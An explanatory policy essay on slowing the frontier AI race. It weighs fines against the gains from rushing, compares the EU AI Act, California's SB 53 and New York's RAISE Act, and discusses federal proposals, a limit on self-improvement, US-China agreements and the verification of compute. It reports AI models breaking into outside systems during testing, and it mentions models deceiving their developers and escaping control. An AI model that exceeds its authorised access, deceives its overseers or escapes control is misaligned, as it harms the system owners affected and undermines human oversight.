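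If the prize in this example is worth $100 billion, a lab gains $10.5 billion by rushing. The highest fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, about a ten-thousandth of that gain. EU law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That is about a seventh of the fine needed to offset the gain, even if the regulator catches every violation.

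Small fines can enforce duties that are cheap to meet. A company that would save $200,000 by not writing a report has good reason to write it if the fine is $1 million, but six more weeks of testing may cost far more than the fine. The power to keep an unsafe model off the market is much stronger, because a lab can't win the race with a model it isn't allowed to sell.

### What the three main laws require

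The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could harm public safety or society on a large scale. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate the risks. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

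The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, contained in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely and uses the same thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

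| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results | Same as California |
| Internal use | Disputed | Follow the company's own published framework; send the state regular summaries of risk assessments | Same as California |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | An emergency services office receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the financial regulator receives reports; the Attorney General can sue |
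| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Neither state law gives officials a comparable power over an unsafe model.

The two states differ mainly on reporting. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, where the new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it may not help employees in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in October.

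### Disclosure without a minimum

Neither state law sets a minimum level of safety. A lab with a duty to disclose can still rush, as long as it is open about doing so.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company chooses what the framework requires and can weaken it later, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose two labs have each promised eight weeks of testing. If one cuts this to two weeks and publishes the change and its reasons on time, it has obeyed the law, and its rival is under the same pressure to follow as it would be without the law.

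Disclosure can reduce that pressure a little. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a rival's published claims more believable. But labs send their summaries about internal use to the state in confidence, so the summaries can't reassure rivals about unreleased models, where a lab could most easily cheat.

The EU's duty to mitigate risk comes closer to a floor, because a developer that found a serious danger and did nothing would break the law even if it published everything. But Article 55 doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be, so the Commission and the courts will have to settle that case by case.

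California and New York both considered real safety floors first. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in 2025. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the ban.

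New York's amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

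### The first enforcement

The first test of the EU's powers concerns the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

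The companies may be able to rely on the EU AI Act's research exemption, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

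The Commission has a reasonable answer, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes another way the Act might cover unreleased models. A company can count as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. On this reading, the Act might cover an unreleased model that a lab already uses to do its everyday research, but not one that the lab is only testing. The companies could reply that they do most of this work outside the EU.

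Labs increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones. If the exemption covers everything before release, the EU's safety floor applies only to products, and labs racing each other can still cut corners on safety in the research behind them.

California's law, SB 53, applies to internal use but also didn't cover the same events, for a different reason. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the OpenAI break-in fell outside the law. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

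In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### Whether any law has changed a release date

There is no good public evidence that any of these laws has delayed a model or increased a safety budget. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory.

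SB 53 had a more modest aim, so this isn't quite a failure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. Some effects may also appear only in the confidential reports. California's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027.

In the clearest recent delay, Anthropic voluntarily postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are also moving to alignment, security and safeguards, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

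Those are the kinds of changes a safety floor should produce. But the evidence for them is Anthropic's own account, and Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. No law required them, though the prospect of regulation may have encouraged them, since he announced them alongside a proposal for legislation.

### The federal proposals

Congress has passed no comparable law. Four proposals show how far apart the options are:

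| Proposal | Before release | Could the government block a model? | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Company publishes a safety report | No such power reported | Conduct |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government evaluates the model | No | Conduct |
| Amodei's five principles | Government or licensed testers examine the model | Yes, including internal training and use | Conduct and pace |
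| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligent AI | Yes | Pace, by stopping advanced development |

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would impose duties much like those in California's SB 53 and also require outside audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. As in SB 53, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, a weak deterrent for a lab that expects to gain billions by rushing.

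OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, even after a poor evaluation, as long as the developer published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

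OpenAI also proposed mandatory incident reports, but only for deployed models. A month later it disclosed an incident that began in a test environment, which such a rule might not have covered.

Amodei's position has moved further. In 2023 and 2024, as Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains, Anthropic thought that detailed rules might miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency first. By June 2026 he wanted an agency modeled on the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases. His second essay on pacing, in November, lists five principles for legislation:

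1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
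5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry. In Parekh's summary, a company could not train or deploy a model above a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

The fifth principle is closest to a true safety floor, because the required level of safety would rise with the danger. It would be the hardest to write into law, because there is no agreed way to measure whether safety has kept up.

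The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than any of these. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, the magazine *Reason* reported in November. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* objects that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

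Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a federal law. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass and doubts enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

### How a speed limit on self-improvement would work

Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a lab can't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He proposes that the law set this period at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, during which it still allows safety and security work with the new model.

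Suppose a lab has a new model that would let it develop the next one in three months, instead of the six it would take with its old model. If the lab has to wait three months before using the new model, it can do half the work with the old one in that time, then finish the rest with the new one in a month and a half. Development takes 4.5 months instead of three. A 14-day wait would add only about a week.

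The limit has more effect when AI speeds up research more. If the new model made research ten times faster, the lab could develop a successor in about 18 days without a limit, but would need about 3.3 months with a three-month wait. The rule is a sensible way to target the danger because it slows runaway acceleration a great deal and ordinary progress moderately.

Anthropic may have chosen a much shorter wait for itself because a law would make its domestic rivals wait too.

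A lab could get around the rule by dividing one large advance into several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since the two often overlap. Regulators would need someone inside the company to notice either tactic, which is one reason to combine the speed limit with embedded evaluators.

### Costs, and developers that move abroad

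Compliance costs tend to favor large companies. Paperwork that costs $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. NetChoice, a technology trade group, says the audits in the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk.

The revenue threshold protects most small companies from these costs, but it also exempts startups with billions in investment and few sales. Such a startup could train a frontier model without writing a safety framework, and it would not face SB 53's fines, which apply only to large developers. New York's original law would have covered it, because that law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Spending on computing power is probably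 the better test for a measure against the race, since a well-funded newcomer can put as much pressure on the leader as an established company can.

Developers gain little by moving abroad to escape a safety law if it applies wherever their models are sold or used. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a covered model there, and New York's apply to models that run even partly in the state. Few developers would give up such large markets to avoid reporting requirements.

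Limits on pace are more vulnerable to this objection, because a foreign rival can keep working at full speed even if it sells nothing in the United States. In the speed-limit example, American labs need 4.5 months for each new model. If a Chinese lab started six months behind and needed only three months per model, it would catch up after four models. Amodei's answer is to slow China too, with tighter chip controls, restrictions on remote access to data centers, and better protection against theft and distillation. This could work for a while, but the domestic speed limit would then depend on how well those controls hold.

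### Federal preemption and rules that age

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. OpenAI also wants a federal framework to replace state laws on frontier safety, but not those on subjects such as child protection. A single standard would be simpler to follow, and it could cover every domestic rival, as a safety floor must.

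But Congress could set a weak standard and prevent states from setting stronger ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, says the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow preemption only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

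States can reduce duplication without giving up their own rules. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let officials accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of the state's. This removes some of the burden of complying with differing state laws, which weakens the case for preempting those laws before a stronger federal law exists.

Rules written for one generation of AI may also fit the next badly. California's definition of a critical incident was out of date within a year, and a threshold based on computing power will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes. New York's office can act faster by issuing regulations, though its power mainly covers reporting.

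Broadly worded laws last longer than precise ones. The EU's general duty to mitigate risk may apply to the July break-ins, which California's precise list doesn't cover. But broad wording gives companies more to dispute, as the argument over the research exemption shows. A legislature could combine a lasting duty to keep risk below a set level with technical tests that an agency updates every few months. Amodei's second and fifth principles suggest a similar approach. The agency would need enough skilled staff to keep the tests current.

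## Agreements between governments, above all the United States and China

A law can slow every developer in one country, but developers abroad can carry on. The strongest AI models come from American companies, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese, so slowing the race between countries depends mainly on those two governments.

### Why each government fears slowing alone

The model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much a national measure can reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose two American labs are 0.1 apart in capability, the best Chinese lab is 0.4 behind the leader, and enmity is 0.5. If everyone knows these figures, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If US law stops the American labs from undercutting each other on safety, only the Chinese lab still puts pressure on the leader, which can then raise its safety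 level to 0.8 and cut the risk to 20%. But if the Chinese lab is only 0.15 behind, the same law cuts the risk only to 70%.

The two governments are therefore in much the same position as the labs in the two-laboratory example, but they have more to fear, since falling behind could weaken their armed forces as well as their companies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds Amodei's case about the dangers of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", but accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

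China's leaders presumably have similar fears and may also doubt that American companies are sincere about restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A suspicious government would notice the timing, though it proves little about Anthropic's motives.

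### Four levels of agreement

The third step of Amodei's September plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei describes several levels of agreement, from bans on narrow dangerous uses of AI, through shared testing and a limit on self-improving AI, to full pacing. He wants governments to try this "to the extent this is possible", and names verification as the main difficulty. The parties would have to check very different things at each level:

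| Level | What the parties would have to verify | Where they would find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a narrow dangerous use | Nobody uses AI for the banned purpose, such as designing a biological weapon | In weapons programs and military command systems |
| Shared testing | Each country runs the agreed tests on its real frontier models and reports the results honestly | In labs and government testing bodies |
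| Limit on self-improving AI | People still direct the research, and labs don't use new models to build their successors too soon | In labs' internal records and among their staff |
| Full pacing | Each country's computing power, its training runs and the growth of its models' capabilities stay within the agreed limits | In every large data center and frontier lab |

A narrow ban restricts governments the least, because they can still compete on everything else. It may even hold without inspections if neither side wants to do what it prohibits. For example, a government that let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons would endanger itself as well as its enemies. A ban on AI cyberattacks would be harder to maintain, since such attacks are useful and easy to deny.

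Shared testing would work like a safety floor, but a country could cheat by submitting a weaker version of its model. Inspectors would therefore need proof that the model they tested was the one the lab used.

A limit on self-improvement would be even harder to check. A foreign government can't see from outside whether a lab is obeying a rule such as the waiting period that Amodei proposes for American labs. The parties would also need a common measure of progress for full pacing, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even an evaluator inside the company may not be able to measure progress clearly.

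The first two levels would leave most of the reward for speed in place. The last two would reduce it, but they require the most intrusive checks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes going beyond all four levels to stop dangerous progress instead of slowing it. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people would keep access to today's AI applications.

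### What governments have signed

Governments have so far agreed on principles and on ways to talk:

| Agreement | Parties | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | Nothing specific |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
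| Trump–Xi agreement, September 2026 | United States and China | Nothing about AI itself; it sets up talks and an incident channel |
| Joint statement on human control, September 2026 | 22 countries and the European Commission | No measurable limit on development |

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first global summit on AI safety, held in Britain. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that countries should work together on the risks. The United States and China both signed, which was an achievement, but the declaration did not require either country to change what its developers were doing.

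The Biden–Xi statement is narrower and more definite. It resembles the first of Amodei's levels and rules out one especially dangerous result of an arms race, in which each side automates its nuclear forces for fear of reacting too slowly. The two presidents did not agree to any inspections, and a foreign inspector could hardly examine a nuclear command system anyway, so the promise relies on each side's own interest in keeping it. It doesn't affect how fast companies develop AI.

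Neither the United States nor China signed the statement by the 22 countries and the European Commission, so it doesn't assure either power that the other will slow down. A shared position could still help the signatories press for a wider agreement, and some countries besides the two powers have leverage over the race. The Dutch company ASML, for example, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

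### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

US and Chinese officials held a round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has a good reason to say very little in them.

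The first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it during meetings in New York.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts in which both governments describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026".

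The United States and China don't use the same name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI. The difference matters little for a dialogue, but a treaty limiting certain systems would need a definition both sides accepted.

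The incident channel could be useful even though it limits nothing. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. A quick warning that it was an accident, with advice on how to block the model, could stop them from retaliating.

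The governments would have to agree on when to send such a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by November 17 they had not publicly said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. A government also can't pass on a warning until it receives one from the lab, and the lab might take days to learn what its own model had done, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

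On November 10, Bessent outlined a more ambitious agenda, in which he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This would be a step towards shared testing, but China's public summary didn't list those subjects.

It isn't clear whether the November round took place. By December 5, neither government appears to have announced that it had, and no result was public. The officials may have met privately, or the meeting may have been postponed.

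Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the report doesn't mention a round of the AI dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

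### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, gives its four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
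- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called this a dangerous tipping point. But none of the four guardrails limits self-improvement or speed. The compact is closer to an international safety floor, and like the White House accord, it could let each country decide what counts as an adequate check. The compact may become more precise, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

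Trump's opposition to global rules could block an agreement, because the G20 works by consensus. The principle of human control is less likely to be an obstacle, since Xi endorsed it in Shenzhen. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarizes a report by Politico, also mentions China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be easier to assemble, but without the United States and China it would have the same weakness as the September statement by 22 countries.

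Britain is also postponing its own dedicated AI law while it seeks the agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible, since a national law can't bind a foreign rival. But if the G20 talks drag on, Britain could end up with neither a law nor an agreement.

### How to check an agreement

Most proposals for verification start with AI chips because a frontier model needs so many of them. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second might manage about 40% of that in practice. The banned run would then take 2.9 million chip-days:

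| Chips in use | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 32,000 | About 3 months |
| 100,000 | About 1 month |

A secret cluster of 1,000 such chips therefore poses little threat to this limit, but a country with 100,000 could exceed it between two quarterly inspections. The more chips a country has, the more often inspectors need to visit.

**Counting chips.** A register of new AI chips is feasible because manufacturers keep sales records and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Tracing chips already sold would be harder. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told the US Senate on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Outsiders also have no sales records for many of the chips China makes itself.

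Software can help establish where a chip is by timing its replies. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of it, and can't be in Shenzhen, more than 2,000 kilometers away. But a company in Shenzhen could still be renting the chip over the internet, so the parties also need to know who is using it.

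**Inspecting data centers** is easiest at the largest sites, which draw hundreds of megawatts and need huge cooling systems. Analysts can find these sites in satellite images and estimate the computing power inside. Inspectors on site could count the machines. Neither method shows whether a data center is training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Smaller sites in ordinary buildings may escape notice.

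**Monitoring training runs** means checking what the chips compute. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. If an inspector later found a snapshot, the developer would have to describe the training that produced it, and the inspector could repeat a small part of that training to check the description.

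Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run uses 10% of the chips at a site, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it uses 1%, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. But sampling works only if the inspectors know about all the chips and nobody can tamper with the snapshots.

| | What is possible now | What is still missing |
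|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registering new sales and checking some locations | A full count of chips already sold, smuggled or made in secret |
| Data centers | Finding large sites and estimating their power | Seeing from outside what the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Examining the records of a developer that cooperates | Tamper-proof monitoring that both governments trust and that reveals no secrets |
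| Models | Testing a model that a developer supplies | Proving that it has no stronger model elsewhere |

Trust is the hardest part of verifying a slowdown. If American engineers designed the monitoring hardware, Chinese officials would suspect that it could secretly spy on their data centers, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese hardware. Inspectors who saw enough to confirm compliance might also learn how to build a better model. In METR's public reports, Anthropic already redacts evidence that could help other developers, and it would be much more reluctant to show that evidence to a Chinese inspector than to METR.

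Better algorithms would also weaken a limit based on computing power. If developers needed two-thirds less computing each year for the same result, a model that took 32,000 chips today would need only about 3,600 in two years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. Monitors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use, but developers now improve models partly by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results, which looks much like ordinary use.

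These gaps are a reason to start work on verification before a treaty exists. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. For instance, the two governments could let engineers from both countries try to fool a test site's monitoring system, which would not commit either side to a limit.

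### How far the missile analogy goes

The Soviet Union and the United States limited their missiles while they were enemies, so deep distrust doesn't rule out an agreement. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on offensive missiles, SALT I, in 1972. The incident channel could likewise lead to a broader agreement, though nine years would be a very long wait given how fast AI is developing.

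SALT I capped launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count them. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Neither side could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried, and SALT I didn't limit that number. Both then fitted more warheads to each missile, adding thousands to their arsenals under the agreement.

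SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A treaty that capped only AI chips could have the same loophole. Chips, like launchers, are physical objects that can be counted, but a country could use better algorithms to get more out of each chip, just as it could put more warheads on each missile.

Later treaties relied on inspections as well as satellites. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. They checked what left the factory but did not see most of the work inside. Inspectors could not monitor an AI lab this way, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours and carry out on a few drives.

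A missile silo has only one use, so destroying it doesn't harm the economy. An AI data center also does ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would have to tell permitted from forbidden uses of the same machines. AI is closer to biology in this respect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after signing it.

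A few hidden missiles also made little difference when each side had over a thousand, so verification didn't have to be perfect. Whether this is true of AI depends on how large a lead cheating could bring. If one secret training run could produce a model that nobody could ever catch up with, a small violation might decide the race before the other side could respond. If the run would bring only a few months' advantage, the agreement would still be useful even if inspectors missed some cheating.

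### The opposing strategy: widen the lead

One side can also try to get so far ahead that it has time to be careful, instead of both agreeing to slow down. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and supporters of these controls argue that they make AI safer. They reason that frontier AI needs enormous computing power, that the United States and its allies control most of the supply, and that cutting China off will slow its labs. American labs could then use part of their lead for testing and safety research, without relying on China to keep a promise, as a treaty would.

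Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, largely thanks to American companies, and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The gap is large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

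The two countries' models are much closer than the two sites, and a comparison of two sites doesn't measure the overall gap between the countries. The best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind the strongest American ones. Chinese labs have partly made up for their lack of chips with efficient methods, distillation and computers rented abroad.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, released the newest US rule on November 15 to stop Chinese companies from renting access to restricted chips in third-country data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil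 and Thailand, with an exception for some American customers.

The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI dialogue with China, helped write the rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls remained major disputes after the meeting.

A wider lead over China reduces risk only if someone uses the extra time to be more careful. An American lab that is a year ahead of China but a week ahead of another American lab still has a strong reason to hurry. Export controls therefore work best alongside a domestic limit on pace, which is the combination Amodei wants. In November, Amodei restated his third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

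### Whether controls make the race worse

Critics think the controls make China race harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a belief among US policymakers that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. If China's leaders come to share that belief, they will have strong reason to spend heavily on their own chips and rush their own models. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. It might try to steal the leading models or sabotage the data centers that run them.

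In the Armstrong model, export controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase enmity. In the earlier example, with domestic rivalry under control, the American leader has a lead of 0.4 over China and enmity of 0.5, which gives a 20% risk. If export controls widen the lead to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the leader can be fully safe. But if they also raise enmity to 1, so that each side thinks the other's success is as bad as a disaster, the risk rises to 50%.

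There is little evidence on the second factor. China was investing heavily in chips before the strictest controls, and it would probably want its own industry even without them. But the controls give it another reason to build one, and this may make verification harder in the long run, because foreign suppliers can't help count the chips that China makes itself.

Some people go further and treat winning the race as the safety policy. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. The best argument for this view is that the winner will decide how the world uses the technology, and that a democracy is more likely than an authoritarian state to answer to its public when something goes wrong. A treaty that China secretly broke could also leave the United States less safe and less powerful.

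But this argument assumes that the winner controls the AI it has built. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to stay in control of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. Winning protects a country more against a hostile government than against a loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer is dangerous whichever country built it, and a developer that hurries to beat China has less time to prevent an escape.

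The two strategies could support each other if the United States allowed more chip sales to Chinese data centers that accepted monitoring. China would then have a reason to let inspectors in, and the United States would get a better count of the chips. However, the US lead would shrink, and China could later expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Neither government appears to have proposed such a deal, and "holding the line" on export controls leaves little room for one.
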